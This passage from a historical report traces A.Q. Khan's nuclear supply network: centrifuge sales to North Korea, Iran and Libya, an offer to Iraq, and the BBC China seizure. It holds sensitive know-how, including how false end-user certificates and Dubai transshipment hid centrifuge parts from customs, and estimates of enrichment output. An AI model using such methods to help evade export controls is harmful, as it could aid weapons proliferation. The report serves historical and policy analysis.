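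Pakistani officials have given different figures for the number of centrifuges Khan sent to North Korea. In August 2005 a Japanese news agency asked Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president, about reports of 20 machines. He confirmed that Khan had passed on centrifuges, "parts and complete", but could not remember how many, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Musharraf On Khan & North Korea*. The next month he told The New York Times it was "probably a dozen", AFP (2005) reported. In his 2006 memoir, *In the Line of Fire*, he put the number at nearly two dozen, including both P-1s and P-2s. He also wrote that Khan had supplied a flow meter (an instrument that measures how gas moves through a cascade), special oils, and coaching that included visits to centrifuge plants. Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the military body in charge of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, gave the figure as a dozen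 in a 2008 briefing covered by AFP.

Khan had just taken back part of his confession. He now said that a North Korean plane had collected centrifuges in 2000 and that the Pakistani army had supervised the loading (Ahmad, 2008, *Qadeer links Musharraf to nuke delivery*). In reply, Kidwai denied that the army had any role but agreed that the transfer took place while Musharraf was in power, which means after October 1999. Their agreement on the approximate date is some evidence for it, because they were accusing each other of lying about almost everything else. The related claim that North Korea paid with missile technology is also disputed.

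A dozen centrifuges could not make a useful amount of weapon-grade uranium, but American officials thought they would have been enough for North Korea to copy the design. Musharraf was unsure whether Khan had supplied any UF6, but said it was immaterial because one or two cylinders would not be enough for a nuclear programme. A bomb does take far more, nearly six tonnes of natural uranium by Holdren's figures, but learning to run a centrifuge takes much less. Iran said that its first tests with gas, in 1999 and 2002, used 1.9 kilograms of UF6.

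Whether North Korea also got a weapon design is unknown. Musharraf suggested that Khan had not supplied one, Dawn reported. He said that Khan knew about enrichment but nothing about bombs or their triggers, and that North Korea must have found those things itself or "from somewhere else and not from Pakistan". But Khan could have sold drawings of a bomb without understanding them, and investigators had by then found in Libya a design from his network. A few weeks later Musharraf conceded that two years of questioning had not established whether North Korea and Iran had received the same design.

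North Korea has denied buying enrichment technology, and Pakistan has let no outsider question Khan directly. The IAEA could submit written questions, while the CIA, according to Corera, had to send its questions through Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's main spy agency. Khan's answers to the CIA therefore passed through officials with an interest in what he said about the army. The supplier lists that Albright and Hinderstein believe North Korea received are even harder to confirm, because a list leaves no contamination and needs no shipping documents.

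Some independent support came in 2010, when North Korea showed an enrichment plant to the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker. According to Zee News, the IAEA reviewed his observations the following year and found the cascade layout and the size of the casings "broadly consistent" with a design that a clandestine supply network had spread. This similarity makes a sale of designs much more likely, but it does not show how many machines Khan sent or when.

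### The offer to Iraq

The best-documented offer was to Iraq, and it probably led to no sale. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected, and United Nations inspectors found a large store of documents at his farm. They included a memo from Iraq's intelligence service, the Mukhabarat, to the secret nuclear weapons programme, dated 6 October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. A translation appears in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Correspondence between the MIC and the Petro Chemical Group* (1990).

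According to the memo, Khan was willing to give Iraq bomb designs and help it enrich uranium. He would obtain equipment and materials from Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai. He wanted a technical meeting, but the crisis over Kuwait ruled out meeting him in person, so the Mukhabarat suggested meeting an intermediary in Greece. The Mukhabarat judged that Khan and the intermediary were acting for money. *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2004) puts the price at $5 million in advance plus a 10 percent commission on everything the network bought for Iraq.

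The intermediary was a Pakistani named Malik Zahid, who said he worked for a company owned by Khan's brother, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Project AB*. He left a written sales pitch, which said that Pakistan had needed ten years and $300 million to get the bomb, but that Iraq could use Pakistan's experience and contacts to get one in about three years for $150 million. The pitch added that two or three Pakistani scientists might be persuaded to resign and move to Iraq, according to The Day's *Saddam weighed nuclear 'package' deal* (2010).

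Jafar Dhia Jafar, who headed the Iraqi weapons programme, replied that his organisation had ignored such proposals in the past because hostile parties used them as traps. Pakistan was an American ally, which made a sting more plausible. Jafar wanted the Mukhabarat to find out more about the source, and he wanted a sample that would show what the sellers had. The programme's final reply asked for part of a detailed bomb design and the calculations behind it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Khan's Bomb Offer to Saddam's Iraq* (2010) takes this as a sign of serious interest, because weapon design was where Iraq most needed help.

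Former leaders of the programme told inspectors that no sample ever arrived. The Gulf War began three months after the memo, and Albright and Hinderstein suggest that the two sides may have run out of time. According to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, Iraq also maintained that it had followed up no outside offers except the foreign help with centrifuges that it had already declared. Iraq's own memos contradict this, because they show that it asked for a sample.

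The documents show that a man claimed to speak for Khan, but not that Khan sent him. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making an offer, and the IAEA had not settled the question when its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. The strongest reason to believe the intermediary is that his terms, including purchases through Dubai, resemble those of the network's later sales to Libya. Inspectors had the Iraqi papers years before those sales became public.

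### Syria, Egypt and others

The evidence for other offers is much weaker. Pakistani investigators reportedly found that Khan's middlemen had approached Syria but never supplied anything. Albright and Hinderstein repeated this report but thought it needed further checking. They also wrote that Egypt was believed to have turned down an offer and that Saudi Arabia might have received one. No documents like the Iraqi memos have surfaced for any of these countries.

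Khan visited 18 countries between 1997 and 2003, and people have tried to identify further customers from his travels. He could have met buyers on these trips, but he also had suppliers, property and friends abroad. Corera reports that in the network's later years, intelligence agencies overheard businessmen around Khan discussing a new deal with a customer who remains unidentified. In an article that Arms Control Wonk highlighted in 2011, the analyst Joshua Pollack argued that India, Pakistan's main enemy, was the network's fourth customer, but no government has confirmed this.

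### What each kind of transfer was worth

Drawings were the easiest thing to sell, because the network could copy them at almost no cost and carry them in a bag. They gave the buyer dimensions, tolerances and a parts list, which saved years of design work but were not enough to build a working machine. Iran had P-1 drawings from 1987 and by its own account still could not make reliable centrifuges in the mid-1990s. Iran's three researchers might have failed with any drawings, so some of the delay reflects how little Iran invested.

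Unlike a drawing, a sample centrifuge gives the buyer finished parts to measure and compare with its own, so a dozen machines could matter to North Korea. Iran's first purchase was less useful than it sounds because Iran received, by its own account, only some of the parts of one or two machines.

A buyer of bulk parts can skip manufacturing, the stage at which Iran was stuck. Iran assembled and tested P-1 centrifuges from 1997, first fed one with UF6 in 1999, and by 2002 was running the gas through as many as 19. But the buyer depends on the seller's quality control, and Iran spent years dealing with defects. It also had to learn to make its own parts if it wanted more than 500 centrifuges.

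Supplier contacts help a buyer do without the network. Iran's P-2 contractor had the centrifuge drawings but lacked these contacts. He thought that Iran could not make the steel rotor with its bellows, so he designed a shorter one from carbon fibre and built seven. He found nearly all his materials in Iran, but needed foreign bearings, oils and magnets. He bought 150 suitable magnets, but suppliers cancelled his orders for tens of thousands more. A list of companies willing to sell to Pakistan might have solved this problem.

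Training and advice pass on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and which drawings and manuals leave out. An engineer who has crashed hundreds of centrifuges can often tell a beginner why one is vibrating. Iran got some of this help from its meetings with the network, and North Korea got more if Musharraf's account of coaching and plant visits is right. Such help is hard for outsiders to measure afterwards, because inspectors can count rotors but must rely on the participants to learn what was said at a meeting.

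### Cautious buyers

Khan's customers were slow to buy. Iran waited six years between its first and second deals, assigned few people to the project until 1997, and said that its officials did not meet with the network again after June 1999. Iraq asked for proof before it would negotiate, and Egypt and Syria reportedly bought nothing.

Part of the reason is that a buyer in such a market could not sue over bad parts. The Iraqi memos mention fears of both fraud and entrapment, and Iran's experience shows that the fear of fraud was reasonable. Sellers of designs also have to show some of the design to prove that they have it, and the customer can keep whatever they show. Jafar's request for a bomb design with its calculations would have tested the offer and given Iraq something valuable even if it never paid.

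Suspicion therefore helped keep the technology from some buyers, and governments can increase it by running real stings. It is an unreliable defence, because a buyer's doubts can fade once a seller has delivered to someone else. The refusals are also poorly documented, and governments have good reason to say they declined. A cautious buyer did not necessarily expose the seller, either. Iraq hid its papers on Khan's offer for almost five years, and inspectors obtained them only after Hussein Kamel defected.

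## 1984–2003: Libya's order for a complete enrichment plant

Libya hesitated longer than Iran, but it eventually ordered a complete plant of 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, with everything needed to run them. No other known customer of Khan's ordered nearly as much. The fullest account is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which closed the agency's investigation of Libya's programme. Because Libya had renounced the programme, it gave inspectors better access to its sites, staff and payment details than Iran did.

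Even so, the timeline Libya gave inspectors in December 2003 left out all its contacts with the network before 1995. Members of the network told the IAEA about these contacts in early 2007, and Libya then admitted them. Crail reported in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the omissions did not point to any attempt to keep a weapons capability. The IAEA called Libya's account of its later purchases "consistent" with its findings. It called the account of the earlier dealings only "not inconsistent", the phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm a statement.

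### From refusal to order

In January 1984 Khan told a senior Libyan official what it would take to produce nuclear material, and offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology. Libya turned him down, realistically judging that it lacked the necessary scientists and industry. A European expert was already helping Libyan technicians develop their own centrifuge, but when he left in 1992, after about ten years, they still did not have one that worked.

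Khan met another senior Libyan official between October 1989 and January 1991, and this time they agreed on a sale of P-1 technology. Libya received some drawings and components in January 1991 and appointed a committee of scientists the next month to evaluate them. Libya later told the IAEA that the deal went no further because its officials felt Khan's information was not worth what they had paid for it, and because the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992. Much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw it before some of it went to Iran.

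Libya returned to the network in 1995, though Tahir said the contact began in 1997, according to Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). Tahir said that a Libyan official, Mohamad Matuq Mohamad, asked Khan for centrifuges at a meeting in Istanbul that year, and that further meetings took place in Casablanca and Dubai until 2002.

In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and components for another 200. (The IAEA calls the versions supplied to Libya the L-1 and L-2.) According to a study by the Institute for Science and International Security, reported by Dawn, members of the network had secretly taken the assembled machines from Pakistan's retired stock. Pakistan also supplied most of the components for the other 200, but not the magnets or the aluminium rotors. A company in Malaysia made the rotors.

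Two sample P-2s arrived in September 2000. One lacked the surface coating that stops UF6 from corroding the metal, so Libya could not have enriched uranium with it. Libya nevertheless ordered 5,000 P-2s and later raised the order to 10,000. The order also included vacuum equipment, piping, electrical drives, and the equipment to feed gas into the cascades and draw it off. Albright and Hinderstein note that normally only states or large corporations in industrialised countries obtain a ready-made plant of this kind, with their governments' full knowledge. The network also offered continuing technical help to get the plant running.

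Libya also needed UF6. It told inspectors that the network had agreed to provide 20 tonnes, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004). About 2 tonnes arrived, in two small cylinders in September 2000 and a large one in February 2001. Khan told Tahir that UF6 had gone to Libya by air from Pakistan. The Malaysian police wrongly described this material as enriched uranium. The IAEA's tests showed that the large cylinder and one of the small ones contained natural uranium and the other depleted uranium, according to its follow-up report of the same title (August 2004). The agency later traced the cylinders' route but could not establish where the uranium came from.

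In late 2001 or early 2002 the network gave Libya documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. Albright and Hinderstein identify the design as a Chinese warhead weighing about 500 kilograms and less than a metre across, which was too big for Libya's Scud missiles. The documents included handwritten English notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. The note-takers added jibes at Munir Khan, who ran the rival Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, so they probably worked for A.Q. Khan.

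Libya told the IAEA that it had done nothing with the weapon documents and had not even checked whether they were credible. Inspectors found this surprising, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. But they saw no sign of weapon work at the military institutes, factories and universities they visited, and they concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components of a bomb.

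### What 10,000 centrifuges could have produced

The Arms Control Wonk estimate for the P-2 and Holdren's figures for a fairly simple bomb together give the yearly output of the plant:

- 10,000 machines × 5 SWU = 50,000 SWU
- 50,000 SWU ÷ 202 SWU per kilogram = about 248 kilograms
- 248 kilograms ÷ 25 kilograms per bomb = about 10 bombs

Albright and Hinderstein also estimated roughly ten weapons a year. They did not publish the output per machine behind that number, but they estimated that Iran's 500 P-1s could produce a quarter of a bomb a year. If a bomb takes the same amount of work, each P-1 produces about 2.5 SWU a year, which is half the output of a P-2, as expected.

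These estimates assume that every centrifuge runs all year at full output. In a cascade, Iran's version of the P-1 produces only about a third of what Albright and Hinderstein's estimate implies. If Libya's P-2s had fallen short by the same proportion, the plant would have produced enough enriched uranium for about three bombs a year, still enough for a serious weapons programme.

The plant would have run out of uranium long before that. Ten bombs a year would take about 57 tonnes of natural uranium, or 85 tonnes of UF6. The 2 tonnes that Libya received would have yielded about 6 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, a quarter of what one bomb needs. The full 20 tonnes would have been enough for two bombs.

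Libya did have plenty of uranium in the form of ore concentrate, known as yellowcake. Between 1978 and 1981 it had imported concentrate containing 1,587 tonnes of uranium, enough to supply the enrichment plant for more than 25 years, but it had no means of turning this into UF6. In 1984 it had ordered a modular conversion plant from a Japanese company, but the equipment for making UF6, which was part of the order, never arrived. In 1995 Libyan scientists asked their government for equipment that could make 15 to 30 tonnes of UF6 a year, at most about a third of what 10,000 P-2s would have used. The government did not buy it. Libya may have expected the network to keep supplying UF6, or it may not have planned that far ahead.

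### A million parts

A centrifuge has about 100 different components, so Libya's order came to about a million parts. Pakistan could spare only a few hundred old centrifuges. The network therefore had most of the parts made elsewhere, in about half a dozen main workshops, and chose each workshop for the materials and machines that a particular part required. The IAEA listed suppliers in 13 countries, including Japan, South Korea, Spain and Liechtenstein.

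Most parts took a similar route. A workshop imported metal or subcomponents, made its part and sent it to Dubai with a false end-user certificate, a document used to show the exporting country who will use the goods and for what. In Dubai, members of the network repackaged the parts and shipped them to Libya. Customs officers in the country of manufacture saw goods leaving for a busy trading port, and anyone who checked a crate on its way to Libya would have had trouble telling who had made the contents.

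The best-known workshop was Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) in Shah Alam, Malaysia. It had about 30 permanent staff and belonged to a group that served the oil industry. Tahir had first planned to make the parts in Turkey, but in 2001 he offered the business to SCOPE. The company made 14 types of aluminium component, none of which rotated, and sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. These made up about 15 percent of the components for Libya. In October 2003, Western governments seized parts on the BBC China, including 2,208 casings from SCOPE, enough for less than a quarter of the centrifuges on order.

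Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and ring magnets from parts they imported from Europe and elsewhere. In South Africa, Johan Meyer's company Tradefin Engineering built the equipment for feeding UF6 into the cascades and removing it.

Libya was also to have its own factory, code-named Workshop 1001, to replace broken centrifuges and make more after the first 10,000. The network delivered machine tools for it in late 2001, mostly from or through Spain and Italy. According to Tahir, Peter Griffin drew up the layout and twice arranged for seven or eight Libyan technicians to take courses in Spain on how to run a lathe.

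Nobody managed to make the P-2's steel rotor in quantity. Tradefin tried and failed, and Dawn's account of the Institute's study suggests that the network had trouble finding any workshop to make the rotor and its bellows. According to DefenceTalk, Gerhard Wisser admitted in 2007 that he had imported a flow-forming machine into South Africa in the early 2000s and re-exported it. Manufacturers usually make steel rotors with such machines, which stretch metal into thin-walled tubes. Albright and Hinderstein thought that Libya might have had to make whatever parts the network could not, which would have left the hardest component to the least experienced manufacturer in the chain.

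### Who knew what the parts were for

SCOPE's staff believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Urs Tinner, the son of the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner, joined the factory as a consultant in April 2002 on Tahir's recommendation. According to the Inspector General of Police, he took back the drawings each time the staff finished a component, saying he was protecting trade secrets. He also erased the drawings from the factory's computers. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file with him.

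The materials would not have alerted SCOPE either. It bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, in grades not subject to export controls. When police showed Malaysian nuclear experts photographs of the seized parts, the experts could not say for certain that the parts belonged to a centrifuge, and said they could fit many industrial or household machines.

The police findings should be treated with some caution because they rest largely on what Tahir told his interrogators, and because a major shareholder in SCOPE's parent company was the son of Malaysia's prime minister. But the experts' uncertainty makes it believable that machinists who saw only casings, flanges and clamps did not guess their purpose. It is weaker evidence that the company's managers were unaware, since they could have asked why a customer in Dubai needed thousands of identical precision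 parts and why his consultant kept removing the drawings.

The Turkish suppliers had more evidence of what their equipment was for. It included frequency converters, the part that had exposed Pakistan's buyers in 1975. Tahir named two Turkish engineers, Günes Cire and Selim Alguadis. Cire had already worked with Henk Slebos on purchases for Pakistan, and Tahir said that Alguadis had known Khan since the 1980s. A supplier who had known Khan for years probably understood the business, but that does not prove what he knew about a particular order.

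The main participants in South Africa certainly knew the equipment was for uranium enrichment. The feed and withdrawal equipment connects to every cascade in a plant, so its builder has to know roughly how the plant works. Meyer, who had relevant experience, admitted to prosecutors that he had known its purpose. According to the Mail & Guardian (2006), prosecutors alleged that Wisser and his colleague Daniel Geiges had met Meyer while working on the apartheid government's nuclear programme, and that Geiges had approached Meyer in the late 1980s about making part of an enrichment plant for another client.

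Wisser pleaded guilty in September 2007 to unlawfully manufacturing components for enrichment plants in Libya and Pakistan, according to *AQ Khan Trial* (2007), a diplomatic cable from the US Embassy in Pretoria. He acknowledged working with Khan, Tahir and Gotthard Lerch.

Khan and his colleagues supplied the designs, and the coordinators turned them into separate orders for parts, so only a few people needed to know what the whole order was for. This protected the network from a curious machinist or customs officer, but any one coordinator could expose much of it. The Washington Times (2012) reported, based on Swiss prosecution documents, that Urs Tinner, his brother Marco and their father did so by helping the CIA against the network.

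### Where the money went

Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments to the network, but the agency did not publish a total. Some of the smaller sums are known. Tahir's order with SCOPE was worth about 13 million Malaysian ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time. Wisser agreed to forfeit profits of 6 million rand in South Africa and another 2.85 million euros abroad, together worth more than $4 million.

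Wisser, one intermediary, made more profit from the trade than a whole factory received in revenue for cutting 300 tonnes of aluminium into parts. The comparison is rough because his profits included his work for Pakistan. Libya was paying mainly for people who knew what to order and how to hide it. A legitimate manufacturer could hardly compete for this work, and an engineer with the right contacts could earn a great deal from a single customer.

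Libya also paid for equipment it never received. According to Tahir, this included pipes for Workshop 1001, which Lerch was supposed to obtain from South Africa but did not. A consignment of UF6 process equipment for the P-2 plant had also not arrived when Libya gave up its programme. Libyan engineers had seen a complete set of the supporting equipment on a training visit to another African country.

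### What Libya achieved

Libya completed its first successful test of a single P-1 by October 2000, more than three years after the first machines arrived. Late that year it began to install three small cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. In April 2002, before any of the cascades was complete, it decided to move the equipment to another site for security reasons. Between May and December 2002 its engineers ran two more successful high-speed tests, again without uranium.

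The P-2 programme never reached the testing stage. Components began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but they included no rotating parts. Libya did have two sample rotor assemblies, one of which is shown in the Institute for Science and International Security's photograph *P2 Rotor Assembly*. When inspectors examined the bulk deliveries in January 2004, the boxes were still unopened.

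Libya said it had never enriched uranium. Inspectors found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium on some of the equipment, as they had in Iran, and Libya attributed them to contamination on imported parts. In May 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA centrifuge components for testing. With the help of those samples, the agency concluded that Libya's explanation was consistent with its findings.

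### Why it got no further

The missing rotors are enough to explain the failure of the P-2 programme. Without them, no amount of skill or organisation in Libya could have turned the delivered parts into working centrifuges. Libya also had little time, since it gave up its programme only a year after the main deliveries began. But more time would have helped only if someone had learned to make the rotors, and neither the network nor Libya had done so by the end of 2003.

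The P-1 is a better test of what Libya could do with what it bought. Libya had 20 complete machines from 1997 and parts for many more, but five years later it had not finished a cascade of nine. Lack of time does not explain this well, although the move in 2002 must have delayed the work by some months.

Libya clearly lacked tacit knowledge. The network trained Libyans in welding, gas handling, quality control, heat treatment and the use of computer-controlled machine tools, at sites on several continents. But according to Libya, they got no practice in assembling or operating a centrifuge. They had a full set of P-1 drawings, with manuals for assembly and testing. The three planned cascades needed 92 machines, however, and only 20 had arrived assembled, so Libya would have had to build at least 72 by following instructions. Inspectors found parts of crashed rotors at the test site, which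 is consistent with a team learning by trial and error, though faulty parts could also have caused the crashes.

The Libyan state also handled large technical projects badly. The modules of the Japanese conversion plant began to arrive in 1986 without instructions for assembly or operation, and most of them stayed in storage until 1998. Between 1986 and 2003 the government repeatedly changed which bodies ran the nuclear programme, and Libya blamed these changes for the loss of many of its records. In 2004, rearranging the drums of yellowcake so that inspectors could count them took several months, partly because the necessary equipment was not available. These problems support Kemp's view that Libya's own institutions held it back.

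Iran's experience suggests that Libya was not unusually slow. Iran first put gas into a centrifuge four or five years after it received its P-1 parts. Libya was at most a year or two behind that pace when it moved its cascades in 2002, despite a much weaker engineering base. Both countries spent years on a machine that Pakistan had already mastered, even though they had drawings and finished parts. Lack of practice is the explanation that fits both cases. Weak institutions probably made the problem worse in Libya by leaving few trained people to learn from their mistakes.

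Albright and Hinderstein thought that Libya could have assembled the P-2 plant in about four or five years if it had carried on and the network had stayed hidden. They assumed the network would keep providing technical help, which could have made up for some of the experience Libya lacked. But Libya would have needed 10,000 steel rotors that nobody in the network had managed to make and, for each year of full operation, about 40 times as much UF6 as it had received.

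## 2000–2004: surveillance, the BBC China seizure and Khan's confession

American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000, before Libya ordered its 10,000 centrifuges, that Khan was selling enrichment equipment abroad. They watched him for more than three years before they moved to shut the network down.

### How the agencies got inside

Clues had been reaching Washington for a decade. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005) reports, citing two former American officials, that the CIA heard in 1989 that Khan was supplying Iran with centrifuge designs and parts. Robert Einhorn read about the Iranian link when he joined the State Department's nonproliferation bureau in 1991. He and his colleagues knew Khan travelled a lot, but assumed he was buying, and they thought Iran had turned to Russia for its nuclear supplies. Albright and Hinderstein also write that Western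 suspicions that Pakistan was helping Iran date from the early 1990s, and that governments did little in response.

Khan was hard to spy on at home, because Pakistani officials knew the Americans were interested in their nuclear sites and guarded their scientists. The Libyan order moved much of his business outside that protection, to workshops in Malaysia, South Africa and Turkey and a shipping base in Dubai, which all depended on telephones, email and private businessmen. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Americans most likely first penetrated the network by eavesdropping.

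Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes agreed assessments for ministers, noted in April 2000 that the network was supplying enrichment equipment to at least one Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By September it was warning that the network was expanding to mass-produce parts for large cascades. In March 2002 it concluded that Khan had moved his base to Dubai and set up production in Malaysia, and by July it considered him central to every part of Libya's nuclear weapons programme. Intelligence agencies also learned which banks and shipping companies the network used. A British government commission made much of this public in July 2004, and two American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the commission's account matched what the CIA had shared with MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service.

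The American record is similar but less detailed. In 2005, a US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction reported in its Libya chapter, *Case Study*, that by 2000 the agencies had information about centrifuge shipments from the network to Libya, and that they later learned Libya had also got a weapon design from Khan. The commission kept the methods classified, but George Tenet, who directed the CIA from 1997 to 2004, said in a speech after he left office, "We were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms."

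Some of the access came from human sources. James Lawler, a CIA officer who specialised in recruiting foreign spies, led the agency's Khan "takedown team", according to the Intelligence Studies Project at the University of Texas. The journalist Douglas Frantz, interviewed for WHYY's *Peddling armageddon*, described an agent code-named Mad Dog who recruited a Swiss machinist with drinks, dinners and blackmail. The description fits Urs Tinner, the consultant at the Malaysian factory who kept taking back the drawings. If the machinist was Tinner, the CIA had a source inside the factory whose parts it later seized.

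The agencies were good at learning what Libya had bought but much worse at judging what it could do with it. In 1999 American analysts estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon in 2015 at the earliest. Two years later they moved the date up to 2007, assuming that foreign help would continue. Libya had not yet finished a cascade of nine machines when they made that revision. According to the commission's *Case Study*, the analysts had equated buying parts with making them work, partly because so much of their intelligence was about purchases. Analysts are prone to this error when their best sources are inside a purchasing network.

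Even the purchase records had gaps. The CIA believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million. When American officials mentioned the figure, the Libyans replied that they had thought the price was $200 million, according to Tenet's memoir as quoted in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023).

### Libya asks for talks

Libya approached the British before anyone had stopped a shipment. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) reconstructs the negotiations from Tenet's memoir and interviews with nine former officials. In March 2003, as the Iraq war began, Saif al-Islam Qadhafi, a son of the Libyan leader, Muammar Qadhafi, and Musa Kusa, Libya's external intelligence chief, told MI6 that they wanted to "clear the air" about unconventional weapons. They asked the British to bring in the Americans. President Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair agreed to test the offer through their intelligence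 services. The CIA gave the job to Stephen Kappes, one of the two top officers in its clandestine service.

Kusa admitted in April that Libya had broken nearly every arms control treaty it had signed. He wanted a sign of good faith in return and did not mention verification. Kappes refused to offer anything until the United States could check for itself. Further meetings in May and August went no better. In early September Qadhafi received Kappes in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986, shouted at him for almost fifteen minutes, and then said calmly that he wanted to "clean the file". He lost his temper again when inspections were mentioned, but thought "visits" by experts might be possible.

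After six months of talks, Libya had still not set a date for a visit. It was also still taking deliveries from Khan.

### The seizure

The Los Angeles Times reported that British intelligence received a tip in August 2003 about a shipment due to leave the Malaysian factory for Libya, and that American satellites tracked it. The shipment, the factory's fourth, went through Dubai as usual and was given new papers there. The crates left on the BBC China, described as "used machine parts".

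The BBC China passed through the Suez Canal into the Mediterranean. According to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*, German authorities had been brought in, the German shipping company was contacted, and a US Navy vessel escorted the ship to port. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand* reports that the ship was less than two days from Libya at the time.

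On 4 October 2003 (3 October according to Tobey), the BBC China made an unscheduled stop at Taranto, in southern Italy. By one account that RUSI relates, American and Italian officials handed the captain a list of container numbers to unload. American military trucks then took five 40-foot containers, which held thousands of centrifuge components, to a guarded warehouse nearby. The governments involved kept quiet about the operation until after Libya renounced its programme.

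The secrecy helped protect the informers the CIA already had in the network. The agency could not show their reports to Libya or Pakistan without putting them at risk. The Americans and British could instead show the crates from the ship, without telling the Libyans how they had found them.

The search missed a container of P-2 components on the same ship. IAEA inspectors later reported that it had "escaped the attention" of the authorities and reached Libya in March 2004, according to the Mail & Guardian. Reuters reported in the Business Recorder that the parts had been put together in Turkey and had also travelled through Dubai. Libya told the IAEA about the container at once, and the container then left the country. David Albright called the episode an example of the "failure of export controls", according to Dawn's *West missed N-shipment for Libya from Turkey*.

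The container took five months to make a two-day voyage, so it probably spent some of that time ashore or on another ship. It did no harm, because Libya had already given up its programme. But the agencies knew exactly which Malaysian containers to ask for and overlooked a Turkish one beside them, which suggests they knew much more about some parts of the supply chain than others.

Other parts that Libya had ordered never arrived. A State Department official, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2005), could think of three explanations: the suppliers had cheated Libya, the goods had gone back to the sender, or somebody else had them.

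### What the Proliferation Security Initiative contributed

Bush had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003, a few months before the seizure. Its members promise to use their existing legal powers to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials. They also practise interceptions together. The PSI is voluntary and has no headquarters or staff of its own. It began with eleven countries, including Germany and Italy, and about 60 had endorsed it by 2005.

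American officials soon presented the BBC China seizure as proof that the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) worked. *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, by Boese, collects their statements. In February 2004, Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said the PSI had proven its worth by stopping the shipment. In May 2005, as secretary of state, she still credited the PSI and wrongly said the cargo had come from North Korea.

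But John Wolf, assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the seizure, told Boese that the operation was "separate" from the PSI and had grown out of earlier work against Khan. A foreign official agreed, saying it was carried out in the spirit of the PSI but was not a PSI operation. Within days Rice was saying only that the initiative had provided a "framework for action".

The two CIA men closest to the case disagree about the PSI's role. In his memoir, Tenet wrote that catching the ship "had almost nothing to do with that program". Kappes told Tobey that the PSI was the reason they could get the ship into harbour. They may have had different stages in mind. Spies found the cargo, which no agreement among governments could have done. Getting a German company to divert its ship and an Italian port to receive it required cooperation between governments, and Germany and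 Italy had both recently promised to help in such cases.

Tobey concludes that the ship would almost certainly have been stopped without the PSI, but that the PSI almost certainly made stopping it easier. That seems about right, although the second claim is hard to test. Germany had intercepted such cargoes before the initiative existed, and, as Boese points out, membership gives a government no new legal power. Stephen Rademaker, another assistant secretary of state, thought the argument missed the point, because the PSI existed to make such operations easier. He counted anything its members stopped together in its favour, a standard the PSI could hardly fail to meet.

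Cirincione and Williams (2005), in *Putting PSI into Perspective*, called the initiative a good programme "puffed up out of proportion", a useful extension of export controls that could not stop proliferation by itself. Its later record is hard to judge because members seldom discuss operations. The Arms Control Association reported that Robert Joseph, one of the PSI's architects, said it had played a key role in helping to stop more than 30 shipments and gave the BBC China as his example.

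### Libya gives up its programme

On 7 October a British intelligence officer told the Libyans about the seizure and showed them evidence of a secret centrifuge programme. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. This could well be true, since Libya had placed the order years earlier. The Libyans then agreed to let in a team of American and British experts, which arrived on 19 October.

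The first visit was only partly successful. Nobody had briefed the Libyan technicians, and some suspected that Qadhafi was testing their loyalty. The visitors got a few more admissions by packing their bags and threatening to leave. They went home after ten days knowing that Libya was still holding back, especially on nuclear matters.

In late November Kappes and his British counterpart confronted the Libyans with more evidence. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, Libya admitted that it had a nuclear weapons programme, had bought UF6 for it, and had weapon design materials from Khan. It handed over the drawings in two plastic shopping bags.

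The public statement took another week. On 16 December American, British and Libyan officials met in London, where the Libyans offered a three-paragraph draft that mentioned no banned weapons. After six hours they agreed to name each category. Blair telephoned Qadhafi on 18 December, told him the statement had to be clear, and promised that London and Washington would respond positively. After more drafts, Libya's foreign minister announced on 19 December that the country would eliminate its programmes, and Qadhafi endorsed the statement.

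A US Air Force transport plane took the UF6 and the most important centrifuge parts out of Libya in January 2004, and a ship took the bulkier equipment in March. Libya's disclosure of its chemical weapons was less complete. After Qadhafi fell in 2011, the interim government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had never declared.

### Musharraf, the confession and the pardon

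The Americans approached Pervez Musharraf before they stopped the ship, because the seizure would warn Khan and he might flee. On 24 September 2003, at a meeting in New York, Bush asked Musharraf to see Tenet about something extremely serious. Tobey dates the conversation with Tenet to the next morning, while Tenet, in his memoir excerpted in Dawn's *Tenet showed nuclear blueprints to Musharraf* (2007), dates it to the 24th.

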